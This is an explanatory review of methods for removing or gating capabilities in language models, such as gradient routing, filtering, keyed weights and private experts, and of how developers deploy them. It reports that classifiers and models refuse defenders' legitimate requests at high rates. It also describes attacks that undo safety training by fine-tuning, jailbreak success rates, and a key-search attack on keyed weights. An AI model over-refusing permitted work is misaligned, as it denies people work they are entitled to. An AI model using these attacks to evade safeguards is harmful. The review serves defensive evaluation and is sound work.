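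Routing reduces core performance even when the labels are nearly perfect. With only 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, SGTM forgot Spanish almost as thoroughly as a model trained with a perfect filter, but its English was only about as good as that of a model 80% of the way through training with a 99% filter. When Shilov and colleagues varied the quality of the labels, the loss in English was largest for the most accurate classifiers, while SGTM's advantage in forgetting was especially large for classifiers that caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Routing is therefore least useful to a developer with an excellent classifier.

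### Real labelling errors

In the GRAM experiment, Roland and colleagues split each part of the corpus into a labelled and an unlabelled half. The labels were therefore in effect missing at random, and every unlabelled virology paper had plenty of labelled papers like it.

A real classifier makes systematic errors. It will catch nearly every paper in a virology journal but miss a passage on viral mutation in a farming manual, because that passage looks unlike its training examples. Absorption depends on the same kind of resemblance, so the module may be least likely to absorb the text that the classifier tends to miss. GRAM would then do worse with real errors than with random ones.

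A wrong label is also worse than a missing one. If the classifier mislabels a virology paper as core, GRAM sends the paper through the core, mostly with every module off, so the virology module can't absorb it. The developer should therefore label a text as core only when the classifier is sure, and leave doubtful texts unlabelled, as SGTM does.

The best evidence so far on realistic labelling errors comes from the Wikipedia experiment, which used a real classifier's labels and in which SGTM did better than filtering. Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as the target and found the same pattern. GRAM has not yet been tested in a comparable way. A developer could do this cheaply by training small models on a real classifier's labels and scoring them on a few thousand documents hand-labelled by experts.

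### Several modules at once

So far each profile has had at most one special capability, but a laboratory studying radiation damage to viruses might need both virology and nuclear physics. GRAM and FT-LoRA can offer all sixteen profiles from one training run only if their modules or adapters still work when combined.

Roland and colleagues tested each method both with only virology on and with all four capabilities on. GRAM's virology score stayed high in both cases, although no training batch had run with all four modules on. FT-LoRA's scores fell in every category when all four adapters were on.

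They have no clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that each LoRA adapter trains alone on a frozen base. If all four domains need some of the same adjustments to the base, each adapter learns them separately, and switching on all four adapters applies them four times. GRAM's core keeps learning from the special domains during training, so it can make the shared adjustments itself. Testing combinations in the version of GRAM that uses LoRA adapters would show whether the training method or the kind of module is responsible.

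A developer who prefers FT-LoRA can get around the problem by training a separate adapter for each combination. Four domains have eleven combinations of two or more. If each adapter trains on 40 million tokens per domain and an equal amount of core text, the eleven adapters need about 2.2 billion tokens, or 14% of the tokens used in the 800-million-parameter run. That is practical, although an adapter for all four domains may have to be larger than usual. With ten domains there would be 1,013 combinations, and the developer could train adapters only for the ones that customers request.

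### Adding restrictions instead of permissions

Roland and colleagues combined permissions, whereas Vanagas and colleagues combined restrictions. The good result for GRAM therefore does not necessarily contradict the subtitle of the Vanagas paper, *Security Composes, Utility Does Not*.

Each restriction lowers the rank of some of the model's MLP matrices. The main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 of these matrices, each with ten possible ranks, so there are 10⁸⁴ configurations. A search found one configuration for restricting biology, one for chemistry and one for cybersecurity. Each affects four or five matrices. For a user under two restrictions, the developer gives each matrix the lower of the ranks that the two configurations assign it.

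The researchers split their test questions in half, used one half for the search, and scored the result once on the other. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each configuration lost on the second half. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the unrelated ones are philosophy, history, law and economics. The last column shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) relative to the unrestricted model.

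| Restrictions | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Hazardous cybersecurity | Related subjects | Unrelated subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09× |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10× |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12× |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18× |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37× |

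Vanagas and colleagues use "security composes" to mean that a second restriction doesn't undo the first. For example, adding the chemistry restriction to the biology one increased the drop in accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 3.8 points to 6.8. They prove that this must hold if lowering a rank can never raise accuracy. But when they lowered the rank of one matrix at a time, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. When they combined restrictions, accuracy on the second half of the questions never recovered by more than 2.4 points, and none of the recoveries was statistically significant.

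"Utility does not" means that restrictions which are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a model's margin for the right answer to a philosophy question is 1.0, and each of two restrictions lowers it by 0.6. The model still answers correctly under either restriction alone, with a margin of 0.4, but answers wrongly under both, with a margin of −0.2. If every question were like this, neither restriction alone would lower accuracy but the two together would reduce it to zero, so no formula can bound the combined damage from the separate scores. The effect was large in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, where no single restriction changed accuracy on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points but all three together lowered it by 17.1.

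Perplexity is more predictable, since the three separate increases multiply to 1.09 × 1.10 × 1.12 = 1.34, close to the measured 1.37. Every combination in the table exceeds the limit of 1.10 that Vanagas and colleagues set. Searching directly for a combined restriction can keep the increase within that limit, so a developer should do that instead of combining restrictions found separately.

These restrictions are too weak to serve as safeguards. The unrestricted model's accuracy on hazardous biology was 40 points above guessing, and the biology restriction removed less than a tenth of that. It also lowered accuracy on chemistry more than on biology. The chemistry restriction appeared to remove 16.0 points on the questions used to search for a configuration, three times as much as on the other questions. Any developer who runs such a search therefore needs to keep some questions out of it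 for testing.

GRAM avoids much of the problem because most core batches train its most restricted version, which has every module off. The developer never has to stack restrictions on a model that wasn't trained for them.

Customers can also combine capabilities without the developer's help. If one has access to virology and another to cybersecurity, they can pass each other questions and do at least as well in each domain as the better of the two. Vanagas and colleagues account for this in their definition of security, which requires that a capability withheld from every member of a group stay unavailable when the members pool their answers. No method of removal prevents customers from pooling the capabilities they do have, even if each customer gets a separate filtered model. A developer who considers virology and cybersecurity especially dangerous together therefore has to vet customers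 for connections with each other.

### Twenty topics and six million articles

Roland and colleagues used Simple Stories to test how many capabilities a developer can switch separately. They raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 but turned on only one module at a time, so the test did not measure how many can be on together. The removable topics always made up 20% of the training text in total, so each topic's share fell from 5% to 1%.

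Core performance stayed at about 0.88 and retain performance between 0.89 and 0.91. Forget scores ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and elicited forget scores from 0.71 to 0.84, both rising modestly with the number of topics. Roland and colleagues attribute the rise to having less text for each topic. The choice of topics may also contribute, since they added topics in alphabetical order and some are much harder to remove than others. Without filtered models for each number of topics, we can't tell how much of the rise is due to GRAM.

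A module for each topic becomes impractical when there are millions of things to remove. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method called NULLs that can switch off any one of about six million Wikipedia articles in a billion-parameter model. Each MLP has 500 hidden units that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator seeded with an article's title picks 100 sinks from the pool for that article, so the developer doesn't need to store the selection.

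Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average. Each sink is used by about 75,000 articles, but almost every article has a unique combination of sinks. Ghosal and colleagues explain the separation by interference. The shared units train on every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing what they have learned about an obscure fact. The sinks for the article containing that fact face far less disturbance and learn it first, which leaves the shared units little to learn from the article. Facts that appear in many articles do accumulate in the shared units.

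To forget an article, the developer runs the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model then lost the facts that only the forgotten article contained, kept those that other articles repeat, and closely matched a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged the repeated facts about as fast as the unique ones. The model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests of general ability, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

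Keeping repeated facts suits a developer responding to a copyright complaint about one article, but not one trying to withhold virology. Thousands of articles discuss viruses, so most of what they have in common would end up in the shared units, and switching off any number of the articles' sinks wouldn't remove it. The developer would have to define all of virology as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues similarly treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source, alongside 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never trained on them, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

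GRAM also protects the core more strictly than NULLs does. It freezes the core during some of the special-domain batches, while in NULLs every text updates the shared units. Roland and colleagues suggest that freezing the core may isolate the removed capability better, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

NULLs is also less suitable for published weights. Anyone who has the model and knows an article's title can regenerate its selection of sinks. The developer could delete those sinks before publication, but each deletion removes 1.25% of the pool, so deleting the sinks for about 55 articles would remove half of it. Ghosal and colleagues propose permanent deletion, but their experiments only switch to another article's sinks. They also supplied the correct article for each question, which a real product would have to identify.

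### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

All the comparisons above use small models, and a developer needs to know whether the results hold for large ones. Roland and colleagues trained baselines, filtered models, GRAM and FT-LoRA at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, from about 1 billion core tokens to 99 billion, and kept the special domains at 1% of the core. They scored the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three domains.

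As the models grew, performance on the removed domains fell further below the baseline, while core and virology performance stayed close to it. GRAM and FT-LoRA followed the same pattern as filtering at every size. Rathi and Radford's stricter token filters likewise gave better results in larger models.

The widening gap fits Roland and colleagues' idea that small models learn mostly general language from any text. A 50-million-parameter baseline is still learning grammar and common words from its cybersecurity papers, so a model trained without those papers misses little. A 5-billion-parameter baseline has already learned grammar and learns about cybersecurity from the papers.

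The amount of specialised text may matter as much as the size of the model. The smallest baseline trained on about 2.4 million tokens of cybersecurity text and the largest on about 250 million, roughly a hundred times as much, while the filtered models saw none of it. Because model size and the amount of specialised text grew together, the experiment can't separate their effects. If the text is the main cause, the trend may weaken in commercial models, since the supply of papers on a narrow subject doesn't grow with the rest of the corpus.

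The trend for removed domains is more reliable than the one for retained domains. Below 5 billion parameters, every model except the baseline was trained with uniform batches, which mainly lower the retain scores. At 5 billion, the researchers switched to mixed batches but kept GRAM's extra virology text, and GRAM's virology score jumped well above the trend. They consider this point an anomaly and marked their guess at the correct value on the graph. They also ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so they couldn't measure how much those scores vary between runs.

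The study also doesn't settle whether LoRA adapters have enough capacity to learn a large domain. As the models grew from 800 million to 5 billion parameters, the text in each domain grew about sixfold, while the adapters grew about sevenfold, from 49 million parameters to 351 million. The larger adapters therefore had slightly less text to learn per parameter. A test of their capacity would need to increase the text while keeping the adapter the same size.

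With gradient routing, label errors may do less harm in larger models. In the bilingual experiment, leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which a roughly constant number of malicious documents was enough to influence models of any size. If filtering follows the same pattern as poisoning, a filter for a larger model would have to let through a smaller share of a larger corpus. But a model with 64 million parameters is very small, and total leaked knowledge could still grow if the amount of unlabelled text increases faster than the leakage rate falls.

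The forget score compares each filtered model with a baseline of its own size, and baselines improve with size, so larger filtered models can score lower without being worse at the removed subject. Suppose filtering brought the 5-billion-parameter model's score on cybersecurity down to 0.1, far below every score in the 800-million-parameter comparison except the one for Lisp. The model would then match a 5-billion-parameter baseline trained on about 10 billion tokens. That much training takes about a thousand times as much compute as the entire run of the 50-million-parameter baseline and covers ten times as much cybersecurity text. The large filtered model would almost certainly be better at cybersecurity than the small unfiltered one.

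A malicious user cares about what the model can do, not how far it lags behind an unreleased baseline. A developer who removes a domain from each new generation of models could report a better forget score every time, even as the public version became more capable in that domain. To notice this, the developer has to test every generation on the same practical questions and compare the results with a fixed limit.

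## Choosing a method for a particular use

No method is best on all eight objectives, so the choice depends on who will use the model and what a malicious user could do with it. A developer can choose a method in six steps.

1. List the profiles, who gets each one, and how much traffic to expect.
2. For each profile, decide what an adversary could do: send prompts, fine-tune the model, or hold the weights.
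3. Set minimum requirements for each profile.
4. Strike out the methods that fail any of them.
5. Compare the remaining methods on cost.
6. Test the chosen method again after post-training, on the version that customers will use.

### Working through the steps

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate the decision about how capable a system may become from the decision about who may obtain a given capability. If nobody should have a capability, the developer can filter it out of every version and doesn't need access control for it. The developer should also create profiles only for combinations of capabilities that someone has asked for. For example, a developer whose only specialist customers are a vaccine laboratory and a security firm needs three profiles, one for each of them and one for everyone else. Filtering then takes three training runs,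 which may be affordable for a small model.

The second step rules out the most methods. If adversaries can only send prompts, every safeguard around the model still works. If they can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, the developer can still inspect their data and close their accounts, but shouldn't rely on refusals alone. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through such a service. If adversaries have the weights, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Toh and Jain also cite a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. They add that an evaluation of the original model is weak evidence about the versions other people make by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or building it into an agent. A hosted model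 should also be treated as if adversaries had the weights if the developer thinks someone might steal it.

The requirement on forgetting should use a score that matches the adversary's access to the model. If adversaries can only send prompts, testers should try jailbreaks and, if the product can search, supply reference documents. If adversaries can fine-tune the model, the requirement should apply to the elicited forget score, measured after as much fine-tuning as they could plausibly afford. If the weights will be published, the requirement should include a wide margin, because the developer can't take them back when fine-tuning becomes cheaper.

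The last step matters most for GRAM, because the effect of instruction training on it is still unknown. If the forget score rises during post-training, the developer could drop examples of the removed domain from the instruction data, or route them to the module as in pretraining. Both remedies are plausible, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested either.

The table applies the procedure to five common cases.

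| Use | Decisive objective | Methods left | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Elicited forget performance | Filtering, or the core of a GRAM or FT-LoRA model | The capability for honest users who run their own copy, and any chance to correct a mistake |
| Hosted service with vetted users | Retain performance | Classifiers, GRAM, FT-LoRA | Depth of removal with classifiers; an existing model with GRAM or FT-LoRA |
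| Finished model | Training cost | Classifiers, unlearning, distillation after unlearning | Durability, or most of the saving in compute |
| Many profiles with little traffic | Memory | FT-LoRA, GRAM | Reliable combinations with FT-LoRA; later additions with GRAM |
| Unreliable labels | Forget performance | GRAM, SGTM | Some core performance |

### Open-weight release

Filtering the training data usually takes a separate training run for each set of capabilities, but a developer who publishes weights needs only one public version, and so only one run. Classifiers and refusals don't work here because anyone with the weights can remove them, and ordinary unlearning doesn't work because a little fine-tuning reverses it.

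FT-LoRA starts from the same kind of filtered model, so the developer can publish the base model and keep the virology adapter for its own hosted service. Publishing a GRAM model without its modules makes sense if many labels are missing, but filtering resisted fine-tuning better when the labels were good.

Either way, the vaccine laboratory can't run its own copy of a model that is good at virology, although it may have confidential data that it doesn't want to send to anyone's server. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) proposes to solve this problem by giving everyone the same file and letting authorised users unlock extra capabilities with a secret key.

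The key is a list of swaps to make inside the network, not a password for the prompt. Each swap exchanges an attention head or MLP neuron with another of the same kind in a different layer. Together, the swapped parts hold about 5% of the parameters. The file runs as an ordinary public model until the user applies the swaps, which rearranges the same weights into a model with the restricted capability.

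The developer has to prepare for this from the start, because swapping parts of an ordinary model ruins it. Training has two stages.

1. The model trains on general text in both arrangements. The movable parameters learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the others learn from both. The public arrangement therefore learns to depend less on the movable parameters.
2. The developer freezes the other parameters and trains the movable ones on the restricted data, in the keyed arrangement, to minimise

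(loss on restricted text) + β × (change in the public model's predictions).

The weight β controls how strongly training protects the public model. Using the keyed arrangement on every twentieth pretraining step adds about 5% to the compute, and the 180-million-parameter public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to reach the same loss. Equal public performance therefore takes about 11% more compute in total. The key takes up about 6 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for a LoRA adapter that performed about as well.

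El Feghali and colleagues used harmless substitutes for dangerous capabilities because their models were too small to test the real ones. A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. In a separate test of instruction-following, the keyed model won over 85% of comparisons and the public one about 15%. A 180-million-parameter model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly in its keyed arrangement, but could recall none in its public arrangement.

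The researchers then attacked the model that had learned the biographies in three ways. They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy stayed at zero for 100 passes over the data, as did that of models that had never learned the biographies. They also applied random parts of the key, and accuracy stayed near zero until they used more than 90% of it. Finally, they tried to identify the movable parameters from the size of their weights. This achieved an F1 score of about 54% but didn't reveal which swaps to make.

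The fine-tuning test is well designed for isolated facts. But someone who wants help with virology doesn't need the exact facts behind the key, only a model that learns virology quickly. The researchers ran their attacks only on the biographies. To test for faster learning, they could have fine-tuned the public arrangement on Spanish and checked whether it learned faster than a model with no Spanish behind the key.

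The partial-key test is weaker still, because a real attacker wouldn't guess at random. An attacker with some of the restricted text could try one swap at a time and keep each one that lowers the loss on that text. Accuracy can stay at zero while the loss falls, so the sharp threshold at 90% doesn't rule out this attack. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test structured searches for the key and have no cryptographic proof that it is secure.

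A key can leak even if it can't be broken. If one employee of the laboratory posts the 6-kilobyte key online, everyone who has downloaded the file can use the capability, and the developer can't revoke the key. Keyed weights are therefore better suited to licensed text or a company's private code than to dangerous virology, which the developer should leave out of the published file. The version with several keys is also less flexible than GRAM, because each level of access includes all the levels below it. Three keys give four profiles, whereas three modules give eight.

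### Hosted service with vetted users

If the developer keeps the weights, the laboratory mainly needs a model that is good at virology, and the public mainly needs safeguards that don't block ordinary requests. A classifier in front of one full model can meet both needs if the developer switches the classifier off for the laboratory. GRAM and FT-LoRA are also options, and they leave less capability for a jailbreak to recover, but they depend on the serving software to switch on the right module for each request.

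*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, August 2026) shows how a developer could check this. Huang and Singh add a second, private pool of experts to two layers of a finished mixture-of-experts model. Before the router picks the highest-scoring experts, they set the scores of one pool to minus infinity, so in those layers an authorised customer can reach only the private pool and everyone else only the original one. The developer's account system decides which pool a request can use, and nothing in the prompt can change that decision. If the authorisation is missing or garbled, the request goes to the original pool.

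The evaluation tests separately whether the private experts stay off for unauthorised requests, whether training changed anything else in the model, and whether the private experts are useful. The first test ran 64 scenarios on Qwen3-30B-A3B, including prompts that claimed special privileges and batches that mixed customers with different rights. The system should have denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. Counters attached directly to the experts matched the routing logs. Training left the public parameters unchanged.

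The private experts, which Huang and Singh had trained to use software tools, were less consistently useful.

| Model and test | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new examples from the training source | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3, a different tool-use benchmark | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3, sealed test with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, new examples from the training source | 9.0% | 36.0% |

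The gain in the first row comes from five questions that only the private experts solved, and there were none that only the public experts solved. If each difference were equally likely to favor either set of experts, the chance of all five favoring the same set would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. In the sealed test, which the researchers opened only once, the private experts solved three problems that the public ones missed and missed four that the public ones solved. A lock can evidently work even when the module it protects doesn't help the customer, so a developer should test the lock and the module's usefulness separately.

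The public model may also still have a capability after the module for it is blocked. The public experts already solved more than half of the tasks in the first row, and Huang and Singh don't claim to have removed anything. If a base model trained on virology papers, blocking private virology experts would withhold only what those experts added. To withhold virology itself, the developer would first have to filter it out of the base model's training data. This would be a form of model branching, with experts in place of adapters.

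Huang and Singh also gave a LoRA adapter of nearly the same size an on/off switch. The adapter was about as useful on the external benchmark, but the counters recorded 1,225 adapter operations during requests that should have used none. That is only 0.04% of the number during authorised requests, and the fault may lie in this implementation rather than in adapters in general. But a developer who looked only at the model's answers could easily have missed these operations.

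### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Anthropic's main safeguards for its strongest models restrict behaviour without removing the underlying capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. At the release on 1 September, it had a verification programme for the life sciences and planned to add Mythos 5.1 to its cybersecurity programme soon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already used this arrangement in June for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

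In cybersecurity, a probe and a classifier screen Fable 5.1's traffic, and on most interfaces blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the company considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 in this field. Mythos 5.1, by contrast, produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test with flaws in the Firefox browser. The public therefore gets the newest general abilities with an older model's ability to attack computers, which is still well above zero and will rise if Anthropic replaces the fallback with a stronger model.

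A classifier can also divide a subject more finely than a module for the whole domain can. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. GRAM could do this only if the developer could split the training data in the same way, and much of the knowledge needed for the two tasks would overlap. Anthropic also gives enterprise customers some of Mythos 5.1's ability without direct access to the model, through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests patches.

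Anthropic accepts that the classifiers block some harmless work. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. It expects the safeguards to trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's, but less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra favour similar objectives. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit. Full access initially went to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure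 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, which, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, offers approved defenders its general models with safeguards adapted to their work.

Astra's protection combines trained refusals with classifiers and account monitoring. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers still have to deal with the remaining 8.5%. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

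OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company uses tools to monitor all external use of Astra for unauthorised actions by the model, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warns customers that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to security.

Both companies favour core performance, the abilities of vetted customers and low training cost. They can also revise a safeguard without another pretraining run. In exchange, they accept more computation per request, some wrong refusals and a model that still has the capability. This is a reasonable choice for a hosted service whose rules may change from month to month. Its main weakness is that anyone who steals the weights gets the full capability, so capability control also depends on the company's internal security. OpenAI therefore encrypts Astra's checkpoints and has tightened the isolation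 of its internal systems.

GRAM had no comparable record in Anthropic's production models as of July 2026, according to Roland and colleagues.

### A finished model

A company that has downloaded a finished model, or can't afford to repeat its own training run, can rule out filtering, GRAM, SGTM and keyed weights. Its choice among the remaining methods depends on whether the weights will leave its servers.

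If they won't, the company should start with a classifier, because it doesn't damage the model and the company can correct it later. Unlearning can then reduce what an attacker gets from a successful jailbreak. It also does some damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, so it makes more sense for a general assistant than for a product that molecular biologists use every day. The company should test the unlearned model with jailbreaks and with examples in the prompt.

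If the company intends to publish the weights, ordinary unlearning does not meet the requirement on elicited forget performance. Unlearning followed by distillation might meet it, but the strongest version needs most of the compute of a new training run, and the evidence for it comes mainly from small models. A company that can't pay for this should keep the model on its own servers.

The company's task is much easier if it wants to give some customers a capability that the finished model lacks, because it can train a LoRA adapter or a pool of private experts without changing the original parameters. Huang and Singh did this with a 30-billion-parameter model, but their results were mixed, so the added part may not help with every task.

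### Many profiles with little traffic

Suppose a software company serves 30 customers and each wants a model that knows its private code. At 800 million parameters each, 30 separate models plus a public one would hold 24.8 billion parameters, while a shared base of the same size with 30 adapters of 49 million parameters each would hold about 2.3 billion. Filtering, FT-Full and MaxEnt all need the separate models, most of which would sit idle, which leaves only FT-LoRA and GRAM from the main comparison.

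For customers' private code, FT-LoRA is the better choice. Each customer needs only its own adapter, so the company avoids the problems of combining adapters. It can also add a new customer at any time and delete a customer's adapter when the contract ends. With GRAM, it would have to collect every customer's code before pretraining, and repeat the pretraining for each new customer.

GRAM is more suitable when the list of domains is short and stable but customers want different combinations. A developer serving research institutes might have modules for virology, nuclear physics, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each institute might need two or three. The training run is more complicated, and the developer should test the combinations customers will use, since the published test didn't cover pairs or triples.

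### A corpus that can't be labelled reliably

A developer who doubts its labels should first have experts label a random sample of the corpus and compare their labels with the classifier's. This shows how much of the unwanted text the classifier misses and what kind. If it misses very little, filtering remains the better method, because routing gives up some core performance even with nearly perfect labels.

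If the classifier misses a large share of the text it should catch, the developer can lower its threshold to filter more strictly, or switch to gradient routing. Strict filtering is simpler, but it discards useful text on neighbouring subjects. The gradient routing methods GRAM and SGTM can train on the doubtful text and still remove much of the knowledge gained from it. But nobody has shown that GRAM's modules remain good enough for specialist customers when many labels are missing, so a developer serving a vaccine laboratory should test this in a small model first.

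The same experts need to label the test data. Otherwise, the forget test will lack the kind of virology text that the classifier misses too, and the model will look safer than it is. Some of that text will also end up in the core test, where predicting it well raises the model's score.

### Who decides what a model may know

A government could follow the same six steps to withhold knowledge of a historical event instead of virology. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that filtering, post-training and controls on a deployed model can all be misused this way. They count a restriction as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it.

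Both states and companies restrict what models say. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would correct answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Grok's answers soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt. Restrictions can also spread unintentionally. For example, Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship has shaped the available training text.

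Ball and Hackemann rate filtering as the deepest of these controls and also the most expensive, which limits it to actors with large resources. Methods like GRAM would lower that barrier, because a company could train one model and delete a module from the version it offers in a particular country, without paying for another training run. The deletion could also be harder to notice than a refusal. Users who get a refusal know that the model is withholding something, whereas a model without the relevant module may give a vague or wrong answer.

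Ball and Hackemann consider the counterargument that governments can already censor by other means, such as banning foreign models. But a ban is obvious and deprives the country of everything else the model can do, while selective removal has neither drawback. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards also hurt people. They recommend disclosure to independent auditors, competition among models, and standard tests for suppressed information that don't need the developer's cooperation. Such tests will be harder to design for removed capabilities than for refusals, because a tester must distinguish facts that someone removed from facts the model never learned.

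Supporters of access control can reply that coarse controls already withhold too much, and that finer ones would let more people use capable models. Roland and colleagues make this case for GRAM, and events in cybersecurity support it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. Without a way to treat defenders differently, it would have had to keep refusing them or relax the rules for everyone.

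This is a good reply for people who can pass the vetting. It is less helpful to a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory without the right paperwork, and it doesn't address the problem of a government that wants to restrict information for everyone. The disagreement is therefore largely about who sets the rules. Toh and Jain would rather have independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign levels of access than leave this to developers. That would check a company's self-interest, but a national institute may report to the same government that Ball and Hackemann worry about.

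Huang and Singh write that their method "does not make the policy just". They recommend that anyone who uses it have a legitimate basis for each restriction and a transparent process for appeals. A developer could also publish a list of the capabilities it withholds and notify users whenever one is switched off. These measures would make it easier to tell a safety restriction from a political one, though they wouldn't stop a determined censor.
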